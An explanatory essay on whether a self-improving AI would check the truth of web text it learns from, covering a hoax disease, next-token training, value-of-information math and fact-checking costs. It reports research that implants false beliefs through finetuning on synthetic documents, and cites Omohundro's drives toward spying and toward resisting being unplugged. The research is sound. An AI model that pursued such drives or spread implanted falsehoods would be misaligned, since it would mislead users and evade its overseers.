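# Whether a self-improving AI would check the truth of what it learns from the internet

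## The question and the two usual answers

A self-improving AI system changes its own knowledge or abilities through a process it partly controls, for instance by choosing or writing the text it trains on. The web is the largest supply of such text, but along with useful material it contains mistakes, lies, copies of lies and a good deal of abuse. People who ask whether such a system would check the truth of what it reads mostly give one of two answers. Some say there is far too much to check, so the system will absorb the errors with the rest. Others say a system able to improve itself would notice that errors make it worse, and would discard them.

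Systems of this kind already exist in part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Both figures are the company's own, and its models produced the ratings behind the second.

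### One claim and what a system could do with it

In April 2024, a paper describing a disease called bixonimania appeared on a preprint server, a site that hosts research before peer review. The disease, said to cause dark patches on the eyelids, does not exist. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a doctoral researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it, as well as the paper's author and his university, to show how quickly AI tools take in misinformation. One tool soon gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, another advised people with the condition to seek medical attention, and at least one human researcher cited the paper. The paper contained obvious signs that it was fake. According to the website Mind Matters, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the text stated that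 "this entire paper is made up".

A learning system that meets this claim could simply accept it, and from then on treat bixonimania as it treats eczema.

It could discount the claim, keeping it but giving it less weight because of who made it or how it fits other evidence. Here the author is unknown, nobody has reviewed the paper, and the suffix "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for eye disease.

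The AI could verify the claim, which means testing it against evidence that does not come from the claim's source. It could start by looking for the author's "Asteria Horizon University" in a register of universities. Reading his second paper on bixonimania or the real paper that cited him would not help, because both lead back to the same invention.

Or someone could filter out the paper before the system learns from it. A system that had never read about bixonimania could not tell a worried patient that it is a hoax, so filtering is less safe than it looks. In the forum thread *Diving into the anti-sunscreen movement*, a commenter pointed out that a model may read the same paragraph twice, first stated as fact and then quoted as an example of nonsense. By the spring of 2026, according to Straight Arrow News, ChatGPT was calling the disease probably made-up or fringe, while Perplexity, an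 AI search tool, still described it as emerging.

Richard Fulmer, a retired engineer, suggested in Econlib's *Can AI Fact Check AI* in mid-2023 that ChatGPT could vet its own input by gauging the quality of the source, looking for several sources, and rejecting whatever breaks basic rules. If the only page reporting a celebrity's death is a sponsored one that sells hair-growth products, the celebrity is probably alive. A claim to have built a perpetual motion machine can be rejected because such a machine would violate the first law of thermodynamics. Fulmer would also have ChatGPT doubt that women earn 75 percent of what men earn for the same jobs, because employers could then save money by hiring women. But that is a prediction from an economic theory, and someone with a different theory would write a different rule. A checker that gives this rule the same authority as the first law takes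 a side in an economic dispute without testing anything.

### How a language model learns from a page

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which get the bulk of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of their training. A training program takes a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

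$$L = -\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Suppose the text is "bixonimania causes dark patches on the eyelids", and treat "eyelids" as one token. If the model gave "eyelids" a probability of 0.001, the loss at that point is about 6.9, compared with about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The program then works out which direction to move each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) to lower the loss, and moves each one a small step that way. Then it goes on to the next batch of text.

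Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or whether the model would call it credible, so a model that would call the paper a hoax if a user asked is still updated on it. If anything, the push is stronger for surprising tokens. The push to raise the model's score for the token that actually came next is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.999 for the improbable "eyelids" and only 0.5 for the likelier one.

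The model cannot block an update from a text it is trained on, but the update does not by itself make the model believe the text. The model learns which words tend to follow in a given context, and it may learn that sentences about bixonimania appear in joke preprints and not in textbooks.

### Where judgement can enter

That leaves three places where judgement about truth can come in: before training, during training and at use.

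Before training, people choose the text by writing filtering rules or training a small model to score pages. Alternatively, the learning system picks or writes what it will learn from next.

Training favours some claims over others without anyone examining them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when claims in the training text conflict, models favour those that appear more often or whose sources look more trustworthy. How often a claim appears is a poor guide to its truth because so much of the web is copied, and a liar can make a source look trustworthy.

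When a trained model is in use, it reads pages that a user or a search tool has placed in its prompt, the text it works from when it answers. It can check a page against others and what it learned in training, but reading the page does not change its weights.

The cases worth studying all involve judging text before training, during training, or when a model uses it to answer a question. NELL, a program that began reading the web in 2010, chose which of its own conclusions to learn from next. Language models that train on their own answers do something similar, so in both cases the judgement comes before training, as it does with filters for toxic text. Knowledge-Based Trust, a Google method for scoring websites by their accuracy, could help either to choose training text or to weigh a page when a model uses it. So could Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. Experiments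 that mix true and false training text examine what happens during training. Chatbots with web search have to judge pages when they answer.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these failed. A chatbot that describes bixonimania as real may have trained on the preprints or may have found them in a search. Mind Matters reports that chatbots picked up the condition within weeks. That suggests search, since companies usually take months to train and release a large model, but this is an inference.

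It matters a good deal whether a model picks up a falsehood in training or from its prompt, and Slocum and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this. They finetuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower body of text. For each false fact, they used 40,000 machine-written documents consistent with it, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). For comparison, they left the model's weights unchanged and put the false fact in its prompt, in the most convincing wording they could find.

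They then told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This instruction substantially weakened the belief that came from the prompt, but only slightly weakened the belief that came from training. In a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the finetuned model mostly held its position and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

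The researchers also implanted false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of extending the reasoning consistently reduced the false belief. In one transcript, the model mentions that 350°F is the common advice but still settles on 450°F.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. False claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity obeying an inverse cube law, remained fragile under criticism. Forty thousand documents promoting one story is also far more than most falsehoods on the web receive. Both models are well behind the strongest of 2026, although the paper offers some evidence that the technique is more effective on larger models.

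Training can also change how cautious a model is about what it reads during use. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat any false fact in its prompt like a fact from pretraining, by finetuning it on synthetic documents about many different facts. Each document opens with its fact inside a tag. On some tests the resulting models came close to those trained on one fact at a time, as in the work of Slocum and colleagues, and on others they fell short. The rate of belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew. So a model that sensibly distrusts a web page today could lose that distrust in its next round of training.

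### The two arguments

The case for pessimism can go by the name of the argument from volume:

1. A system that learns from the web takes in more claims than it, or anyone else, could verify one by one.
2. Some of those claims are false, and some of the text is abusive.
3. A learning process absorbs what nobody has checked, whether or not it is true.
4. So the system will absorb falsehood and abuse, and will build on them.

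A version of it appears in the comments under *Ethical co-evolution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay's author argues that current AI trains on huge amounts of human writing and "absorbs everything in this data," so a model trained on racist texts will reproduce racism and even defend it as indisputable.

Another commenter in the same thread was unimpressed: "But this isn't a very brilliant intelligence." A clever person who grows up among racists can usually see both that racism is inconsistent and where it came from, and a machine far cleverer than people should manage at least as much. Spelled out, this is the argument from self-correction:

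1. A self-improving system works to get better at its tasks.
2. False beliefs and biases make it worse at them.
3. A sufficiently capable system can find the false beliefs and biases in its own knowledge.
4. A system that finds such a defect in itself, and is able to change itself, will remove it.
5. So a sufficiently capable self-improving system will discard false and toxic material.

The blogger alby13 defends nearly every step of this argument in *Why Superintelligence Will Transcend Its Training Data* (2025). "Flawed, biased data represents a form of error or inefficiency," the post argues, because a biased hiring program misses talent and a biased diagnostic tool misdiagnoses patients. On this view, a system that pursues results has a reason to correct the bias even if fairness is not one of its goals. It could find the errors by cross-checking against broader data, applying logic,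 or simulating alternatives.

The two arguments contradict each other less than their defenders think, because they are mostly about different machines. The pessimist in the forum thread is talking about current AI and grants that an ideal system could do better. Alby13 is talking about a hypothetical superintelligence and concedes that today's models replicate biased associations "without critical assessment". Both could be right about their own machines, but they disagree about whether current AI would turn into the better kind without anyone arranging it. The pessimist ends the exchange by asking more or less that question.

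Each argument also has a step that needs more support. In the argument from volume, it is the third step. Nobody verifies everything they read, but people do not believe all of it either, because discounting claims takes little effort. Someone who distrusts a website can doubt every page on it without checking each one. The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that a system will absorb some falsehoods, which is almost certain but not very alarming, or that it will absorb enough to spoil its judgement, which is alarming but does not follow from there being too much to check.

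The second premise of the argument from self-correction holds only where the false belief affects the task. A system can believe in bixonimania without writing worse software. And if improvement means a better score from human raters, an error that the raters share won't lower the score and may even raise it. The conclusion also conflates "false" with "toxic", although an insult need not contain a false claim, and a system that has to recognise abuse may do so better if it has read some.

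The cake experiment weakens the third premise. The same training that introduced the error also produced the faculty that is supposed to find it. Logic can reveal a belief that contradicts other beliefs, but not a set of false statements that are consistent with each other. Cross-checking against broader data helps only if those data are independent, and a simulation contains its builder's mistakes. The comparison with a person raised among racists hides this difficulty. People who outgrow such an upbringing have often met the people they were taught to despise, whereas a system that learns only from text can check its beliefs only against more text.

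### Would it try, would it succeed, and should it?

Much of the confusion comes from treating whether a system would try to check a claim and whether it would succeed as one question. Trying depends on its goals and what its training rewarded, while success depends on its abilities and the evidence it can reach. The experiments above show that trying and being able to succeed do not always go together. Anything that took the acknowledgements seriously would have found the bixonimania hoax, yet several chatbots repeated the disease as real. Qwen3-32B was explicitly told to think critically about the reliability of its own knowledge and reasoned at length, but it mostly kept its false beliefs.

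Alby13 adds that a superintelligence might try to correct only the biases that hinder its own goals, which might not be good for people or even comprehensible to them. Its beliefs could then be very accurate where accuracy served those goals, without making people any better off.

Whether it should try is a different question, because the answer can be no. Checking takes effort, and some errors are too harmless to justify it. An ideal reasoner that only wrote software could leave the eyelid claim untested and keep a mildly false belief without making a mistake in reasoning. It would have to look the claim up if it gave medical advice.

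## When checking a claim is worth the effort

Whether a claim is worth checking depends largely on whether the system will act on it. A system that writes software and one that gives medical advice can read the same paper about bixonimania, but the medical adviser has more reason to check it because only the adviser will act on it.

### Why a system with goals would want the truth

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the best-known argument that an advanced system would care about accuracy. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The system has to work out those actions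 from what it believes, so a false belief may lead it to choose an action that fails.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot built to win chess games. If it wrongly believes that an opening is strong, it loses games, so it has a reason to check that belief. His later post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems will be motivated to detect deception and to acquire information through trading, spying or better sensors.

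Omohundro also argues that inconsistent preferences and beliefs leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability has a similar weakness, because an opponent can offer it bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Evolution and markets only put pressure on weaknesses that a competitor is exploiting now, but he thinks a self-improving system would look for every possible weakness and remove it, "if it is not too expensive".

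Removing such weaknesses makes a system consistent but not necessarily accurate. A system that assigns a probability of 0.99 to bixonimania existing and 0.01 to it not existing obeys the rules of probability, even though it is wrong. Consistency therefore doesn't give a system a reason to be accurate, and that reason has to come from its goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, but he lists exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store. An agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never meets a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of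 its own brain.

So the argument applies only to beliefs that a system needs to achieve its goals. The chess robot needs to be right about openings, opponents and anyone who might unplug it, but it never needs to correct a false belief about eyelids.

A system may not know in advance which beliefs will matter. One that writes software could later get work from a hospital. Instead of checking every medical claim now, it can store each one with its source and test it when a decision depends on it. This is easy with a database, but a language model usually has no record of the page where it picked up a claim in pretraining, so it can't start by looking at the source.

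*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's thesis on human beings. If any intelligence with goals developed these drives, people should have them too, yet people don't often try to improve their rationality, and some specifically avoid it. People are an imperfect comparison for a machine that can rewrite its code, because they cannot rewrite their own brains. But their behavior does show that an agent can have a reason to become more rational and not act on it.

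### Why free evidence never hurts on average

When a belief matters to the system's goal, the system should never expect more evidence to lead to a worse decision if that evidence takes no resources to gather, even though evidence can be misleading. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for agents in general in a three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

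Hosiasson describes a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. A free weather forecast is worth having if a bad one would keep him at home. If he would go whatever the forecast, it doesn't help him, but he loses nothing by looking at it.

Good's proof makes this general. An agent must choose one of several acts $A_j$ and is unsure which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility (a number for how good the outcome is) of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true. An agent that decides now takes the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities:

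$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

If the agent first makes an observation with possible results $E_k$, it can choose the best act for each result:

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij} = \sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The two forms are equal because $P(E_k)P(H_i \mid E_k)$ and $P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)$ are both the probability that $H_i$ is true and the result is $E_k$. One of the results must occur, so for each hypothesis the probabilities $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ add up to 1. That makes it possible to write the value of deciding now in the same terms:

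$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The only remaining difference is the position of the "max". An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result, while an agent that decides now has to pick one act for all of them. Picking separately cannot be worse, since the agent can still pick the same act every time. So $V_{\text{look}} \geq V_{\text{now}}$, and the two are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result.

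The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after it checks. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, which Richard Jeffrey quotes in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Under this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its earlier probability conditional on the evidence. The rule treats the evidence as certain, but most checks on the web leave some doubt. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, removes much of this worry by using Jeffrey's own updating rule to prove the same result for uncertain evidence.

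Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. One is that checking a claim does not change the facts on which success depends. A system that asks a fraudster whether his invoice is genuine may prompt him to forge a supporting letter. Bostrom notes that the standard model also assumes that other agents cannot see what the agent knows, but in a negotiation they sometimes can. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions.

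For a system that reads the web, the most important word in Good's theorem is "expected." The agent calculates the expectation from its own probabilities, including its own estimate of how reliable the evidence is, and these may be badly wrong. Someone who checked bixonimania by searching for more papers, and mistook the second hoax paper for independent research, would have become more confident of something false. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that looking is a good bet by the agent's own estimates.

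### Putting a price on a check

Good himself added the condition "provided that the cost is negligible". Checking a web page takes computing time, and sometimes an experiment or a phone call, so a system has to estimate what a check is worth before deciding whether to make it.

Say that acting on a claim gains 10 if the claim is true and loses 20 if it is false, and that not acting gives 0. If the probability that the claim is true is $p$, acting has an expected utility of

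$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

This is positive when $p$ is above two thirds, so without a check the system should act only then. With a perfect check, it acts only when the claim is true, which gives $10p$ on average. The difference between the average results with and without the check is the most effort the check is worth.

| Probability that the claim is true | Best result without a check | Result with a perfect check | Value of the check |
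|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 (don't act) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 (don't act) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 (act) | 7 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 (act) | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Checking a claim is most valuable when its probability of being true is near two thirds, because the system is then least sure what to do. Checking is worth very little when the system is nearly certain either way. If every check reduces the payoff by 1, the system should check only claims with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.95. A rational system therefore checks selectively, even when it has the resources to check everything.

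Real checks are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value and can reduce it to zero. A check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, is worth 4.7 when the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, compared with 6 for a perfect check. When the probability is 0.99, the same check is worth nothing. A negative result would lower the probability only to about 0.92, still well above the two-thirds threshold for acting, so the system would act whatever the result. This is the case in Good's theorem where the expected value is the same with or without the check.

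The stakes matter as much as the probability. If the loss from acting on a false claim is 2,000 instead of 20, a system that is 99% sure should no longer act without checking, and a perfect check is worth 9.9 instead of 0.2. The number of uses matters too. A self-improving system may rely on one claim in thousands of later decisions, or train its successor on it, and then a check that isn't worth making for one decision may be worth making once for all of them. (The values don't simply add up if the first failure would reveal the error anyway.)

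The general rule is Omohundro's "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would do equal good in any use. A system following this rule would spend its next minute on checking the claim where it expects the largest gain, and would stop checking when the minute would do more good elsewhere, such as in playing chess. Bostrom describes a case where the system has nothing better to do. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep testing whether it had really made 32, because each test slightly reduces the chance of a mistake.

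Selective checking can fail because the system uses the very beliefs that may be wrong to decide what to check. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of a large group of claims, of which only 80% are true. It will calculate that a perfect check is worth 0.2 per claim and skip it, when the real value is 4. A system could therefore follow the rule for rational checking exactly and never find its worst errors, because it sees the least reason to test the falsehoods it holds most confidently. It can guard against this by testing a random sample of the claims it feels sure of and seeing whether about 99 in 100 are true.

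### What a source that is usually wrong is good for

A system that has found a source to be unreliable might be expected to throw its text away. Often it shouldn't. Suppose a source asserts a claim P with probability 0.1 when P is true and with probability 0.9 when P is false. Before hearing from the source, the system gives P a probability of 0.5. Then the source asserts P. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{P} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

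The assertion has moved the system from not knowing whether P is true to being 90% sure that it is false. The same assertion from an honest source that was right nine times out of ten would have made the system 90% sure that P is true.

It is easier to see why with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

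$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report if true})}{P(\text{report if false})}$$

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is one ninth for this source. An assertion is worthless as evidence only when the ratio is 1, meaning the source would make it equally often whether or not it was true. A website that publishes whatever gets clicks can come close to this, so a reader learns less from it than from a consistent liar.

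Honest reports are still generally more useful than lies. Reversing a false answer works when a question has two possible answers. But if a liar gives 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, the reader has reason to rule out 450°F and still doesn't know what to set the oven to. A liar who realises that readers are reversing his answers can also start telling the truth sometimes.

Above all, the system has to know which kind of source it is dealing with. If it thinks a source is equally likely to be the liar described above or an honest source that is right nine times out of ten, the probability that the source asserts P is 0.5 whether P is true or false, so the assertion is no evidence about P. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust was an attempt to estimate the reliability of websites from data.

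### Ten copies and ten witnesses

A claim that appears on ten websites looks better supported than a claim that appears on one. How much support the other nine add depends on how the claim reached them.

Take a weak source, one that makes a certain claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so one report raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. If ten such sources each looked into the matter independently and all made the claim, the ratios multiply:

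$$1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

The odds are now about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98. Ten weak witnesses have together produced a strong case.

Now suppose that one source made the claim and nine websites copied it automatically. Given the original report, the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.6. A copy does add some evidence if an editor looked into the story first and would have dropped it if it seemed doubtful. Sources that never copied each other can still share a mistake if they learned it from the same textbook.

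A system that mistakes copies for independent witnesses will overestimate a claim's probability and undervalue checking it. Acting on the claim in the earlier example gains 10 if it is true and loses 20 if it is false. At the correct probability of 0.6, the system should not act without checking, and a perfect check is worth 6. If counting the copies raises its estimate to 0.98, it will value a check at only about 0.3. It will then skip the check and make a bet that, at 0.6, has an expected loss of 2. Anyone who wants a system to believe something false can try to exploit this by publishing the same story under many names.

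Before counting the reports that support a claim, a careful reader has to check where each one came from. This can take less effort than testing the claim itself. A reader can find out in a few minutes that ten articles all rest on one press release, which leaves one source to check instead of ten.

### Predicting a falsehood and believing it

Everything above assumes an agent that forms beliefs in order to act on them. But pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text, including false text, so a good predictor has to be able to produce falsehoods.

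Imagine that 60 of every 100 pages containing the words "the capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and 40 with Sydney. If a model gives Canberra a probability of $p$ and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, where it is about 0.67. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.99, because Canberra is the capital, would have a loss of about 1.85, and training would push the probability back towards 0.6.

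A better model would use the rest of the page to predict which city is named as Australia's capital. Government sites might nearly always write Canberra, while most of the pages that name Sydney might be careless travel blogs. The model could then predict each kind of page almost perfectly, but only if it had learned both which city is thought to be the capital and which writers get it wrong. Learning the correct answer can help because careful writers tend to agree on it.

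A model can predict "Sydney" on the travel blog without believing that Sydney is the capital. For the argument from goals, a system's beliefs are what it relies on when something depends on the answer. The same model could still direct someone who wants to visit Parliament House to Canberra.

Predicting falsehoods is part of finding the truth. In the example of the liar, 0.1 and 0.9 are predictions of what a source will write if a claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule can't be applied without such predictions. A system that has never studied how people lie, copy and make mistakes will find it hard to learn anything from what they write. A self-improving system therefore has a reason to keep a good deal of false text, provided it keeps track of what that text is.

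Training on next-token prediction does not ensure that a self-improving AI will check whether what it learns is true. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on false documents about cakes. In a debate, the model defended baking cakes at 450°F, though it could in principle have learned the documents as one more style of writing to imitate.

Predicting text gives a model less reason to seek the truth than most goals do. A baker who wrongly believes that cakes should bake at 450°F will burn them and may find out why. Knowing the right temperature helps a model predict text only if that temperature affects what people write. If every web page gave 450°F, the model with the lowest loss would predict 450°F too, and its training would not penalize the error.

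## Whether everything on the web could be checked

A system that checks selectively leaves most of what it reads unchecked. According to the argument from volume, it has to, because the web contains too much to check. That could mean that checking everything would cost too much, that no computer could compare so many claims with one another, or that the evidence needed to settle many of them is unavailable. Cheaper computing reduces the cost, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has.

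### What checking a whole corpus would cost

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a public training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which they built from 96 snapshots of the web. Nobody has counted the claims in FineWeb. If there is one checkable claim for every 30 tokens, or about 22 words, the number is

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{30} = 5 \times 10^{11}$$

or 500 billion claims. Checking them all would cost $5 billion at one cent each, and $50 million at a hundredth of a cent. The 30 tokens are a guess, but an error there matters less than the price of a check, which varies a great deal more.

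An early measured price for fact-checking comes from SAFE, an automated checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE splits a text into single facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then runs five Google searches on each fact by default, and a language model decides whether the results support it. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compares SAFE with a cheaper checker, also called FIRE, on the same 559 claims from three test sets. FIRE searches only when the model isn't confident enough to answer at once. The last column below scales both checkers' costs up to the size of FineWeb.

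| Checker and model | Share of false claims caught, across the three test sets | Cost per claim | Cost of 500 billion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 60–77% | 1.7 cents | $8.3 billion |
| SAFE, GPT-4o mini | 44–79% | 0.6 cents | $3.0 billion |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | 54–71% | 0.7 cents | $3.5 billion |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini | 44–67% | 0.06 cents | $300 million |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini, no searches | 36–57% | 0.02 cents | $100 million |

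So the price fell about 27-fold within a year of SAFE's publication, from the most expensive version of SAFE to the cheaper version of FIRE with search. A smaller model accounts for a factor of almost three, and FIRE's method for the remaining factor of ten. Much of FIRE's saving comes from relying on the model's existing knowledge instead of searching. That is a doubtful way to save money when a system is checking its own training text, because the model may have learned the answer from the page it is checking.

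Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, reduced the cost of checking while still using outside evidence. Their checker, BAFE, compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it. On 786 facts from machine-written biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE. BAFE cost about 7 cents per biography, and SAFE cost 49 cents. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a small model trained for checking that cost between a sixth and a third as much as the best-performing large models.

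Checking also takes time. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) tested a checker on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Even with a model of only 4 billion adjustable numbers, the checker took 66 seconds per claim on an H100, a powerful data-center chip. At that speed, checking FineWeb one claim at a time would take about 9 billion chip-hours. Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 chip-hours to train all the test models they used to design FineWeb.

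A checker could skip some of this work because the web repeats itself. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-identical documents across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained. They dropped the idea because it made the corpus no better for training, but a checker could still test one copy of each document and apply the verdict to the rest. That would leave about 130 billion claims, which would cost some $80 million to check with the cheaper version of FIRE with search.

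However, none of these prices includes reading the corpus to find the claims. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) estimates that using an 8-billion-parameter model to pick out factual documents from its developers' entire raw corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers first applied filters that needed less compute, which cut the total computation more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Picking out factual documents is much easier than testing their claims, but letting a small model decide what a large one reads should work for both.

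A large AI company could probably afford to spend a few hundred million dollars on checking everything, so cost alone doesn't rule it out. It is less clear that the company would want the results. ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 76.4% of the AVeriTeC claims, but a program that answered "refuted" every time would have been right on 61%, the share of claims that were false.

Most text also contains a smaller share of false claims than a fact-checking benchmark, so a checker does more damage by rejecting true ones. Suppose 5% of FineWeb's claims, or 25 billion, are false. On one test set, FIRE with GPT-4o mini caught 59% of the false claims and rejected 12% of the true ones. At those rates, it would remove about 15 billion false claims from FineWeb and leave 10 billion, but it would also remove 57 billion true ones. Roughly four out of five of the claims it removed would be true.

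*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking programs, finds the same problem. It concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile only where errors are common or where human reviewers later catch the false alarms.

GPT-4o mini is old and small, and stronger models should make fewer mistakes. But even if a checker caught 90% of the falsehoods, most of its rejections would be wrong unless it rejected fewer than 5% of the true claims. The people who prepare training text don't necessarily try to check whether it is true. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a method for cleaning web text, acknowledges that the method does not verify facts and may keep misinformation.

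### Whether a computer could compare all the claims

A system could test whether its claims are consistent with each other instead of looking up each one. This needs no outside evidence, but a thorough test would take an impractical amount of computing. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) gives the standard illustration of this problem.

The obvious method is a truth table. It has one row for each way of assigning "true" or "false" to the basic statements from which the beliefs are built, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Two independent statements need four rows, three need eight, and $n$ need $2^n$. For 138 statements, that is

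$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds. In 20 billion years, the estimate he used for the age of the universe, it would check roughly $2 \times 10^{41}$ rows, too few to finish checking a set of beliefs that would fit on a few pages.

Better hardware hardly helps, because every additional statement doubles the table. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements. This is a problem for one version of the argument from self-correction. If a system could find its false beliefs only by testing all its beliefs together in this way, no physical system could do it, not even a superintelligence.

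But a program can test consistency without checking every row of a truth table. It can skip a whole block of rows once it finds that none of them makes every statement true, and it can stop at the first row that does. No known method is fast for every possible set of statements, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but ordinary claims are rarely arranged to be as hard to check as possible.

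Cherniak (1983) criticized philosophers for modeling agents with idealized memories. In his later book, he points out that people can think about only a few beliefs at a time and will miss contradictions between beliefs they store separately. Searching everything they remember would take too long, so he concludes that it can be rational to use shortcuts that sometimes miss a contradiction.

For text, the best shortcut is to compare only claims about the same thing. A system can detect that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" conflicts with "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without comparing either to unrelated claims. Comparing every pair of claims in FineWeb would take about $10^{23}$ comparisons. If the system instead gave a language model each claim together with the 20 most similar ones, it would need 500 billion calls to the model, as many as checking each claim once.

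*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that uses language models to look for statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other. The researchers checked its findings by hand, and they estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

So a useful consistency test is possible, although it falls well short of proving that no contradictions remain. A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is wrong, but an editor has to consult the original sources to find out which. The test also misses falsehoods that agree with each other, such as those in the two papers on bixonimania.

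### When the evidence is someone else's word

Even a checker with unlimited money can't settle some claims, such as predictions about 2040 or accounts of most private conversations, which nobody recorded. In the part of AVeriTeC that Putta and colleagues used, fact-checkers found not enough evidence for 7.0% of the claims and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence for another 7.6%. Fact-checkers presumably prefer claims they might be able to settle, so the share that can't be settled is likely to be higher on the web as a whole.

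A liar can deliberately make this kind of claim. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading news articles, then gave the articles to an AI fact-checking agent with web search. Some articles attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies. The agent could not settle these claims without asking an expert or seeing data that isn't public.

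The benchmark answers used to test a checker can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 claims on which FIRE disagreed with the benchmarks. They thought the benchmark's answer might be wrong for 11 of them. Another 15 were about disputed questions, such as whether Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco.

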